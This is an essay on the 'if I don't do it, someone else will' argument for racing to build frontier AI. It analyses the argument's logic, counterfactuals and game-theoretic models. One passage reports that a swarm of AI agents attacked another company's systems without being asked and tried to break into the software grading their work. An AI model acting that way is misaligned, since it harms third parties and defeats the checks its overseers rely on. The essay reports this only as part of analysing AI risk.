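# "If I don't do it, someone else will": the logic of the argument and its use to justify racing to build AI

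## What is the argument, and who uses it?

People use the argument "If I don't do it, someone else will" to justify doing something they admit is harmful or dangerous. Arms dealers and weapons scientists have used it for generations. In the AI industry, it has become a standard answer to why people keep building a technology they think might end in catastrophe.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used this argument on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which implies that others would build AI if the democracies held back, and that it would be worse if those others built it first. He also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. Although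 he opposed stopping, he argued in the same essay for slowing down, and announced a delay to the training of Anthropic's next flagship model. The delay will last at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

### The technology and the danger

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading ones, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies compete with them. Many of these developers are aiming to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even the combined intelligence of humanity. Some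 experts expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research could build its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. People fear it partly because engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. They train the model on enormous amounts of data and then test the result. The work of making a model behave as people intend is called alignment, and it is unfinished. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers have methods for nudging AI systems towards better behaviour but none that can robustly align them.

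The worry became concrete in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the software that was grading their work. The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the one quoted above, Amodei (2026) judged that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic harm. He acknowledged similar, milder incidents at Anthropic. He also feared misuse, in which the AI obeys a user who wants to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

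Many of the people who hold these fears run the companies. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A month later Anthropic listed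 "catastrophic or existential risks to society" in its prospectus among the possible results of advanced AI, and gave no assurance that its efforts to reduce them would succeed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

### Four steps, two versions

Someone who believes all this and builds anyway needs a reason. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

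1. If I don't build it, someone else will.
2. The result will then be no better than if I had built it, or it will be worse.
3. An act that makes things no worse is permissible, and an act that makes things better is permissible or even required.
4. So I may build it, or I should.

Step 1, the counterfactual premise, is the prediction that if the speaker holds back, another actor will do the same thing instead. This replacement may be whole or partial, and it may come at once or years later. The premise alone doesn't show whether the act is right or wrong. Steps 2 and 3 have to connect the prediction to the conclusion that the act is permissible, and people fill them in with two quite different sets of claims.

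The no-difference version of the argument is an excuse. Step 2 is that the result would be the same without me, and step 3 is that I do harm only if I leave the world worse than it would otherwise have been. An engineer can reason this way if she expects her employer to replace her within a month with someone equally good, and so can a company that expects a competitor to release an equivalent product a few weeks later. The conclusion is only that the act is permissible, since an act that changes nothing can hardly be a duty. A person can accept every step and still regret what she is doing.

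The worse-actor version is a justification. Step 2 is now the claim that whoever replaced me would take less care over safety or put the finished system to worse use. Step 3 is the claim that I may, and perhaps must, choose the act with the better outcome. If both hold, building the technology benefits everyone else, and declining to build it starts to look irresponsible.

The no-difference version works as an excuse only if the builders are interchangeable, while the worse-actor version works as a justification only if the speaker is better than the rival. Nobody can consistently claim both about the same rival. Supporting the no-difference version takes only evidence that an equally capable rival is ready to do the same thing, but the worse-actor version also requires comparing the rival's conduct with the speaker's estimate of their own.

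### The employee

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years working on model training, mostly at OpenAI. In his post announcing the resignation, he described both versions of the argument as reasoning he had met among colleagues and no longer accepted. He gave the worse-actor version when he wrote that staff at Anthropic understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he gave the no-difference version later in the post, when he asked researchers at the AI companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

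For an employee, "someone else" can mean the next applicant, who would take the job while the company carried on as before, or a rival company, which would gain ground if enough careful people left this one. The first meaning suits the excuse and the second suits the justification, and an employee may well switch between them without noticing.

Marks, who wrote in a personal capacity, recommended Coxon's thread and stayed in his job. He attributed the industry's persistence to commercial incentives and to developers' belief that they are racing less responsible competitors who will abuse the technology or develop it less safely. He stayed because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. That reason concerns the good he hopes his own work will do, and it doesn't depend on whether someone would replace him. Joe Benton described the same competitive pressure in *Why I left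 Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), two weeks after leaving to join METR, which evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He wrote that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much.

### The company

At the company level, the argument goes back to the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015, months before the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity was almost certainly not going to stop developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email came to light years later in litigation between the two men. It contains the counterfactual premise and the second step of the worse-actor version. The "someone else" is Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before.

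By 2023 OpenAI's leaders were defending the premise in more general terms. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in a blog post that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult. *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop* (Cuthbertson, 2023) quotes their reasons: the upsides are tremendous, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of actors building it is growing fast, and it is part of the technological path the world is already on. They thought that preventing it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. In this version of the argument, "someone else" can be anyone who becomes able to build it as the cost falls.

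Altman and Brockman returned to the subject on 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and assumes that competition between companies and between countries will last. It also says that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September out of caution, "at a real competitive cost".

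Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to form the company in 2021, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). They said they wanted a company built around safety from the start. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) reported that they believed they could not lead on safety through theory and papers alone and had to build advanced models. Amodei now argues that by operating responsibly, Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

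Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind. Anthropic would show that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers would then push other companies to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices decided the matter. He also concedes a tension, since the strategy works better for a company in the lead and a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Coxon's account of what the staff believe is blunter, and much closer to the race that Amodei disclaims. In an interview described in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon objected that people were justifying moving faster by an excessive fear of OpenAI and China, the two candidates for "someone else" as seen from inside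 Anthropic.

### The state

In the United States government's version of the argument, the "someone else" is China. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". The plan opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. It proposes removing regulatory barriers, among other measures. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, which opposes the idea of an AI race, collects the main official statements.

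The plan presents AI mostly as a prize. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came closer to the full argument, because both weighed speed against safety. Vance worried that if America paused to work on safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China). His remark contains steps 1 and 2 of the worse-actor version: we pause, they do not, and we end up under their systems. Hegseth said that "speed wins" when he ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems. He granted that imperfectly aligned AI carries risks but judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater. Politicians in both parties make similar arguments. Republican senator Ted Cruz has called for outracing China in innovation without burdening developers with European-style rules, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate,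 has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind in everything else.

Companies helped to bring the argument to Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. A year later Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells AI to armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, used a full page in the *Washington Post* to tell President Trump that America must win the AI war. Transformer's article casts doubt on whether China is running such a race. Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer.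 But in November 2026 he warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

Talk of winning the AI race relies on a theory that Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, progress compounds, and even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its better AI to develop better weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's power to retaliate. This lets it neutralise every opponent with little loss to itself and keep its position for good. The doctrine assumes that the winner stays in control of the AI it has built. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect much the same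 pace of progress but think that nobody will stay in control. For someone who accepts the dominance doctrine, coming second to a hostile state is a permanent defeat, so step 2 of the worse-actor version needs no further support.

The three levels of the argument depend on one another. An employee considering resigning points to the rival company, the company points to other companies and to China, and the US government points to the Chinese government.

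### The argument at its strongest

A builder's best case uses the worse-actor version of the argument and starts with existing rivals. They already have the staff, chips and money, so the counterfactual premise doesn't depend on a newcomer. If one of them stopped, falling costs would bring in others, and no government or treaty now in force could prevent that.

On this view, the danger also depends on what developers do. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with set odds. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing inside, what safeguards they add against misuse, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless one 20%,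 and that one of the two is certain to build superintelligence first. If they are equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 15%. If the careful developer withdraws to avoid taking part, the risk to everyone else rises by five percentage points, to 20%.

A builder who withdraws would also lose other advantages of being at the frontier. Safety researchers can study the most capable systems only where they exist, and Anthropic even maintains, in the prospectus described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. A leading company can also set an example that competitors have to match. If the rival is an authoritarian state, the dominance doctrine adds the prospect of permanent tyranny.

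A critic wrote one of the frankest versions of this argument. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 forum post, calls trying to build AGI a very bad idea and then drafts the public statement that an honest company should make. The company would admit that it is trying to build something very dangerous that could cause human extinction. It would say that it wishes it did not have to, but that it is going ahead because, given the state of the world, extinction is less likely if it does.

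## Is it the same claim as "if no one else does it, I will"?

A company that wishes it did not have to build superintelligence would presumably stop if everyone else did, so it ought to deny the claim "if no one else builds it, we will". Yet contraposition, a rule from introductory logic, derives that claim from the company's own excuse, "if we don't build it, someone else will". Whether the rule applies depends on what "if" means. On one reading, the two sentences make the same claim, but that claim is too weak to support the race argument. On the reading the argument needs, the excuse is about what others would do and the second claim is about what the company would do, so one can be true while the other is false.

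### One claim in three wordings

Let A stand for "I build it" and B for "someone else builds it". The counterfactual premise has the form "if not A, then B". The reverse conditional, "if no one else does it, I will", has the form "if not B, then A". It is the contrapositive of the premise, formed by swapping the two halves and negating both.

The simplest theory of "if" goes back to the ancient Greek logician Philo of Megara, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, and Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell built it into modern logic. On this theory, "if P then Q" is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case. It therefore means the same as "either not P, or Q". Logicians call a conditional with this meaning a material conditional. Applied to the four possible outcomes, the theory gives this table:

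| I build it (A) | Someone else builds it (B) | A or B | If not A, then B | If not B, then A | If B, then not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | false | true |

Here A stands for "I build it" and B for "someone else builds it". If the conditionals are read as material conditionals, "A or B", "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A" are all false only when nobody builds it. The truth of a material conditional depends only on which outcome occurs, so the three sentences make the same claim. This is elementary logic and holds whatever A and B stand for.

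People can easily mistake the sentence in the last column, "if someone else does it, I won't", for the reverse conditional. It is the converse of the premise, formed by swapping the halves of "if not A, then B" to get "if B, then not A". It is false only when both build, which is a likely result of a race. A developer who says that others will build superintelligence if it doesn't has not offered to step aside once they do.

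Read as a material conditional, the premise is only a forecast that somebody will build the technology. It doesn't specify who will build it or whether anyone's decision depends on anyone else's. It would be correct even if only one company could do the work, provided that company went ahead. OpenAI's leaders defended a forecast of this kind in 2023, when they described superintelligence as part of the technological path the world is already on.

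Two rivals who each use the premise as an excuse are also asserting the same proposition. Suppose that only companies X and Y can build superintelligence. The head of X says "if we don't, Y will", and the head of Y says "if we don't, X will". On the material reading, both have said that X or Y will build it, and neither has said how the other would react to a withdrawal. The same is true of an American official who warns that China will build it if America doesn't, and a Chinese official who warns that America will if China doesn't. The point also holds with more companies, as long as each speaker says "someone else" without naming a rival, because "I will, or someone other than me will" means "somebody will" no matter who is speaking.

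The speaker's own decision to build, which the argument is meant to excuse, is also enough to make the premise true. In the table, "if not A, then B" is true in both rows where A is true. A company that is certain to build can therefore say "if we don't build it, someone else will" without risk of error, even if it has no rivals.

The same trouble arises after the technology is built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts W. V. Quine's point that if conditionals about what would have happened had things been different were material conditionals, they would all be true, because their first halves are false. On this reading, a company that built the technology would be right to say "if we hadn't built it, someone else would have", and a critic would also be right to reply "if you hadn't built it, nobody would have".

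### True but misleading?

There is a good argument for the material reading, even though these results seem to count against it. *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bag containing two balls. If all you know about their colour is that at least one is red, you can conclude that if one isn't red, the other is. In the same way, someone who knows only that at least one of two laboratories has built a system can infer that if one didn't, the other did.

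Paul Grice defended the material reading against the odd cases by separating what is true from what it is reasonable to say. Suppose I know that John is in the pub. If you ask where he is and I answer "in the pub or in the library", my answer is true but misleading, because you will assume I don't know which. Grice would say the same of a developer that knows nothing about its rivals and says "if we don't, someone else will" only because it is going to build the thing itself. Its statement is true, but listeners will wrongly assume that it knows something about other developers.

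Edgington accepts that people can mislead with true statements but thinks this defence doesn't solve the problem, which arises in what people believe, before anyone speaks. Someone can be confident that John is in the pub and still disbelieve that if he isn't there, he is in the library. In another of her examples, a voter expects the Republicans to lose and rejects the idea that if they win, they will double income tax. On the material reading, her opinions are grossly inconsistent, because expecting the Republicans to lose commits her to thinking the conditional is probably true. Yet most people would find nothing wrong with her opinions, or with those of an engineer who is confident that her company will build superintelligence but doubts that anyone else would manage it if her company failed.

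### How sure, if not certain?

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that people judge "if P, then Q" by adding P hypothetically to what they already believe and asking how likely Q is on that basis. Ernest Adams later developed the idea into a logic. The degree of belief in the conditional is then the conditional probability of Q given P, which is the probability of P and Q together divided by the probability of P. On this account the premise and the reverse conditional can differ enormously. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer gives the four outcomes these probabilities:

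| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| I build it and so does someone else | 0.899 |
| Only someone else builds it | 0.090 |
| Only I build it | 0.001 |
| Nobody builds it | 0.010 |

The probability of "A or B" is 0.99, since only the last outcome makes it false. To assess the premise, suppose that the developer doesn't build. The two remaining outcomes have probabilities of 0.090 and 0.010, and someone else builds in the first, so the probability of B given not A is 0.090 divided by 0.100, or 0.90. For the reverse conditional, suppose that no one else builds. The remaining outcomes have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.010, so the probability of A given not B is 0.001 divided by 0.011, or about 0.09. This developer is almost sure that somebody will build the technology and fairly sure that if it doesn't, someone else will. It also thinks that if no one else builds the technology, the odds are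 ten to one that it won't either.

The 0.010 chance that nobody builds is 1% of all cases, 10% of the cases in which the developer doesn't build, and about 91% of the cases in which no one else builds. In general, the probability of Q given P is 1 minus the ratio of the probability of "P and not Q" to the probability of P, so the same small chance of "P and not Q" lowers it more when P is less likely.

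Edgington gives an everyday example with the same structure. If you think it very likely to rain tomorrow, you must also think it very likely to rain or snow, but you may still think it very unlikely that if it doesn't rain, it will snow. So the inference from "it will rain or snow" to "if it doesn't rain, it will snow" fails. *On Stalnaker's Indicative Conditionals* calls this inference "or-to-if" and reports a counterexample from Adams's 1975 book.

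The inference does work when the confidence in "A or B" doesn't rest mainly on A. In another of Edgington's cases, someone is 95% sure of "A or B" and 50% sure of A. That leaves 45% for B alone and 5% for neither, so if A is false, B is 90% likely. An observer with these beliefs about two AI companies could reasonably say that if the first doesn't build superintelligence, the second probably will.

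Frank Jackson, who accepted the material reading, added a condition that developers can use to test themselves. In his early work he held that anyone who asserts "if P, then Q" signals that they would still believe it after learning that P is true. Suppose a company's staff heard tomorrow that the board had cancelled the project for good. If they would still expect someone else to build superintelligence, they are entitled to the premise. Otherwise, they believed it only because they expected their own project to succeed.

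If the developer in the table were sure that somebody would build, the 0.010 would be zero and both conditional probabilities would be 1, provided that each supposition still had some chance of being true. But without complete certainty they can be very different. As Edgington explains, a premise can be arbitrarily close to certain while the conclusion has a probability of zero. That may be part of why the premise and its reverse look alike to people who call superintelligence inevitable, and why they differ for anyone with a slight doubt.

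### Oswald and Kennedy

Even a high conditional probability doesn't tell a developer what its own decision would bring about. Two sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy show what is missing:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Somebody killed Kennedy, so if Oswald didn't, someone else did. But if Oswald acted alone, with nobody waiting to take his place, it is false that someone else would have killed Kennedy if Oswald hadn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses this pair of sentences to distinguish indicative conditionals, which concern what is actually the case, from counterfactual ones, which concern what would happen if things were otherwise. In 1973 David Lewis credited the pair to Adams, but according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, the sentences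 Adams had published in 1970 were about whether Kennedy would still be alive.

An imaginary AI project has the same structure. Suppose a government hires one of two companies, X and Y, to build superintelligence. A journalist learns that one of them is building it, but not which one. She can be certain that if X isn't building it, Y is, and that if Y isn't, X is. In fact X has the contract, and if X withdrew, the government would abandon the project. So the counterfactual "if X withdrew, Y would build it" is false, even though the journalist can be certain of both indicative conditionals.

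In sentences about the past, the verbs show which kind of conditional the speaker means. "If I don't do it, someone else will" is about the future, and philosophers disagree about which kind it is. Dudman, in *Classifying ‘conditionals’*, considers a conspirator who expects Oswald to shoot Kennedy in a plot with no back-up killer. The conspirator believes that someone will shoot Kennedy but need not believe that if Oswald doesn't, someone else will. Yet "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" follows from the fact that someone shot him. Dudman concludes that the sentence with "will" is not just the future-tense version of the one with "did". Likewise, in the race argument, "someone is going to build superintelligence" doesn't imply "if we don't, someone else will", because the speaker may be the only one who is going to build it.

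Edgington still classes conditionals with "will" as indicatives. Morton (2004), in *Indicative versus subjunctive in future conditionals*, argues that they can be indicative or subjunctive, sometimes in the same words. He imagines Lara walking up to a bomb. Live bombs are painted orange, and Lara is too sensible to touch one. The onlookers are too far away to see the colour, but they have good evidence that the bomb is live. They can say "if Lara touches it, it will explode", because they believe the bomb is live. They can also say "if Lara touches it, it will not explode", because her touching it would be a sign that it was a dud.

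Predictions about rivals in AI have the same ambiguity. Suppose the United States would halt frontier development only under a treaty that also bound China. An analyst could then say "if America stops, China will stop", because an American halt would be a sign that the treaty was in force. The analyst could also say "if America stops, China will carry on", meaning that an American halt would not by itself hold China back. Both statements can be right, but an American president deciding whether to stop without a treaty needs the second, because it describes the effect of stopping.

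### Boris, Olga and two AI companies

Around 1970, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed what is now the most popular account of counterfactuals among philosophers. They imagine possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, and rank them by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If P were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in the closest worlds where P is true. For example, when people consider what would happen if someone dropped a glass, they think of a world much like this one in which the glass falls, and ignore worlds where bubble wrap suddenly appears around it.

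Contraposition fails on this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Lewis's example, in which Olga went to a party and Boris stayed at home. Boris had wanted to go but was avoiding Olga, while Olga was hoping to see Boris, and each had reliable information about where the other would be. It is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would have gone. The contrapositive, that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone, is false, because Boris would have gone if Olga had stayed away.

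Suppose two AI companies, Firm F and Firm L, are both building superintelligence. Firm F will build it whatever anyone else does. Firm L has a reciprocal policy of continuing if F continues and stopping if F stops.

"If L stopped, F would build" is true because F's plans never depended on L, so they are unchanged in the closest world where L stops. "If F stopped, L would build" is false because in the closest world where F stops, L follows its policy of stopping if F does, and nobody builds. The two sentences are contrapositives of each other. Read as material conditionals, both are true in the actual world because both firms are building.

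The difference determines which firm can truthfully use the excuse. When L's chief executive says "if we don't build it, someone else will", she is right, because F would build it anyway. If F's chief executive says the same, he is wrong, because the race would end if F withdrew. He may be sincere, since he can see that L is building and may not know that it would stop if F did. If both firms had reciprocal policies, neither could truthfully say it.

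The phrase "if we stopped" also leaves open which other facts stay the same. Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that when we say "if I had struck this match, it would have lit", we assume that the match is dry and the room has oxygen. The sentence becomes false if we add "in a room without oxygen" to the condition. Likewise, a company can be right that its rival would carry on if the company stopped, but wrong that the rival would carry on if the company stopped and offered an agreement that both sides could check. The premise normally concerns a unilateral stop, in which one actor ceases development without any agreement that others will do the same. Even when it is true, it doesn't establish what rivals would do in a mutual pause, in which all the relevant actors stop on condition that the others do.

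One weakness of the closest-worlds account is that it considers only the smallest change to the facts, even when larger changes are more likely. Edgington imagines drawing one straw from a hundred, of which ninety are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. If you draw a 10 cm straw, would a longer one have been shorter than 15 cm? The smallest change makes the straw 11 cm long, so on this account the answer is yes. Intuitively, the chance is only one in ten, because only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm. For a developer, the smallest change might be a short, quiet pause that its rivals barely notice, while a leading company's public and permanent withdrawal might affect them quite differently. A forecast of what rivals would do should therefore cover the likely ways of stopping, with a probability for each response, and not just the stop that differs least from the present.

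### Does the reverse ever follow?

*The Logic of Conditionals* compares nine standard systems, including Lewis's and Stalnaker's, and contraposition is valid in none of them. But some philosophers defend an older theory on which a counterfactual is true only if its second half holds in every relevant possible world where its first half does. Contraposition is valid on that theory, and many examples support it. For instance, if the light would be on whenever someone flipped the switch up, it seems right to conclude that if the light weren't on, the switch wouldn't be up.

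To explain cases like Boris and Olga, defenders of the theory hold that the set of relevant worlds changes in the middle of the argument. The same explanation applies to the two firms. When people discuss what would happen if L stopped, they consider only worlds where F builds, since F is determined to. To assess "if F stopped, L would build", they must consider worlds where F stops, and in those worlds L also stops. So on this theory too, getting from the premise to its reverse requires considering possibilities that the premise left out.

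*Meaning-preserving contraposition of natural language conditionals* (Gomes, 2019) defends contraposition for a large class of ordinary conditionals, as long as the speaker adjusts the verbs to preserve the meaning. "If he comes, I'll leave" should become "if I don't leave, he won't have come", which keeps his arrival before my departure. The class contains conditionals whose first half is sufficient for the second, so a speaker could paraphrase them with "then as a consequence" or a similar phrase. It excludes conditionals that mean "even if".

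The premise can be of either kind. Since F would build in any case, "if L stopped, F would build" means "even if L stopped, F would still build". F's building would not be a consequence of L's stopping, so Gomes's defence doesn't cover it. The defence does apply if a rival would start building only because the speaker had left, as a contractor might take over an abandoned project. In that case, the premise's adjusted contrapositive is "if no one else builds it, we will have built it". This is an inference about what must already have happened, whereas "if no one else does it, I will" can mean a plan to step in when others hold back. A company could accept the inference and have no such plan.

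### The reading that the argument needs

The race argument is about the consequences of a choice, so it needs the counterfactual reading. Both the no-difference version and the worse-actor version compare what happens if the speaker builds with what would happen otherwise, and a forecast that somebody will build supplies only half of that comparison. (Philosophers dispute whether the comparison settles the matter when several people could each have caused the harm alone.)

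*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers the cynical explanation that people build a technology that could kill them because they assume someone else will build it if they don't, and think they might as well get rich first. This reasoning, too, works only as a counterfactual, because the builders have to think that staying out would not save them. If they know only that somebody is going to build it, and they are that somebody, they can save themselves by stopping.

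Decision theory supports the same conclusion. Causal decision theory, a prominent approach, recommends the act that would be most likely to bring about good outcomes if one performed it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Other philosophers think that people deliberate with indicative conditionals, but even on that view, an agent who ignores the difference between causes and signs can make a serious mistake, as the treaty example shows. A government that would halt only under a treaty could treat its own halt as a sign that its rival had halted too. If it then halted without a treaty, it would no longer have any reason to believe that its rival had halted.

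Evidence for the premise therefore has to come from the rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if other actors, such as China, are not planning to build AGI rapidly, there is no urgent need to race towards it oneself. Evidence that many companies are building fast doesn't settle the matter, because some of them may be like L. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace similarly distinguishes people racing from a situation in which going very fast really is the best selfish strategy. She objects that people who justify speed by the need to win presume that the other players are immovably committed, and so give up on coordinating with them. In effect, they assume that every rival is an F.

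Evidence for the reverse conditional has to come from the speaker, because the claim is about what the speaker would do if everyone else stopped. A company that says it would rather nobody built superintelligence is claiming to be like L, and it can't support that claim by describing its competitors. A public commitment to stop under stated conditions, which outsiders could check, would be some evidence.

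The premise and its reverse can also both be true. If two firms are like F, each would go on building if the other stopped, so each can truthfully say, "If I don't build it, someone else will." But neither can give the race as its reason for building, because it would build even without a race.

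## What follows when every competitor says it?

Few people who run AI companies would describe themselves as Firm F. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might be good for AI to advance slightly more slowly than he was predicting, so that society could get it right. Dario Amodei said that he too would prefer a slower pace and thought it would be better for the world. On another panel, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, and he said "I think so". Both men insisted that they couldn't slow down alone. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Hassabis thought a pause would take international collaboration, and Amodei said it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

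Hassabis accepted a mutual pause, but Amodei accepted only a mutual slowdown. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of the AI race, opens with these remarks and presents Amodei as agreeing to the pause, which he has since called infeasible and undesirable. Still, both men said they would welcome restraint if their competitors showed it too. If every competitor means that, it is hard to see how each can also be right that the others would continue if it held back.

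### The offer and the excuse

A firm that says "we would stop if they stopped" is offering to stop, while a firm that says "if we stop, they will go on" is excusing its decision to continue. Suppose that only Firm X and Firm Y can build superintelligence, and that both have the reciprocal policy described earlier for Firm L.

1. Each firm will stop if the other stops and continue if the other continues.
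2. Each firm can see straight away whether the other has stopped.
3. Suppose X stops.
4. By step 2, Y sees that X has stopped.
5. By step 1, Y stops.
6. So "if X stops, Y will go on" is false.

The same steps with the names exchanged show that "if Y stops, X will go on" is false as well.

X can make the offer and use the excuse without contradicting itself, and it would be right on both counts if Y were determined to build. But X's excuse, that Y will build even if X stops, contradicts Y's offer to stop if X does. Y's excuse contradicts X's offer in the same way, so if both companies say both things, at least two of their four claims are false. If the offers are sincere, both excuses are false, and if both excuses are true, neither company would really stop. A listener can work this out without knowing either company's plans, as long as each company can see what the other does.

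Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result for firms that weigh profit against risk instead of following a fixed rule. In their model, two firms push a technology forward at the risk of a disaster that would wipe out the profits of both. A firm that stops can't restart, but it keeps earning from what it has already built. The danger ends only when both have stopped. While the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If both firms are rational, know this about each other and see every stop immediately, neither goes past the point where going further wouldn't be worth the risk even if its rival stood still. This is because a firm that stops there knows that the other will see it and stop too.

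### What could make the excuse true

Several things could break the chain of steps, and the simplest is a larger number of companies. Suppose there are three, and each will stop only when both of the others have stopped. If the first stops, the second and third each see the other still building and continue. Each company can truthfully say that the others would go on without it, even though all three offers to stop are sincere, because the rule itself keeps them building. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms look further ahead, and the result extends to any number of them. The second company would realise that if it followed the first, the third would be the only one still building and would stop as well.

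Amodei seems to think two companies could manage it. San Francisco Download (2026) reports that he said at Davos he would "figure something out" if it were just him and Hassabis.

If one competitor is determined to continue, the excuse is true for everyone else. For American companies, that competitor is usually said to be China. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies petitioned Washington for an international way to slow AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the economist Christian Catalini then asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" But the other companies can still agree to slow down until the determined competitor catches up. Amodei argued in his September essay that developers in democratic countries can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, and no more. With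 a hypothetical lead of eight months, they could spend up to eight months on safety without falling behind.

How much room this leaves depends on how one measures the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei never specifies which capabilities he means, or how an advantage in models would turn into military domination. A country could have the best model while its rival used AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), Chinese models are already as capable as American ones by some measures. On those measures, Amodei's rule would allow no slowdown.

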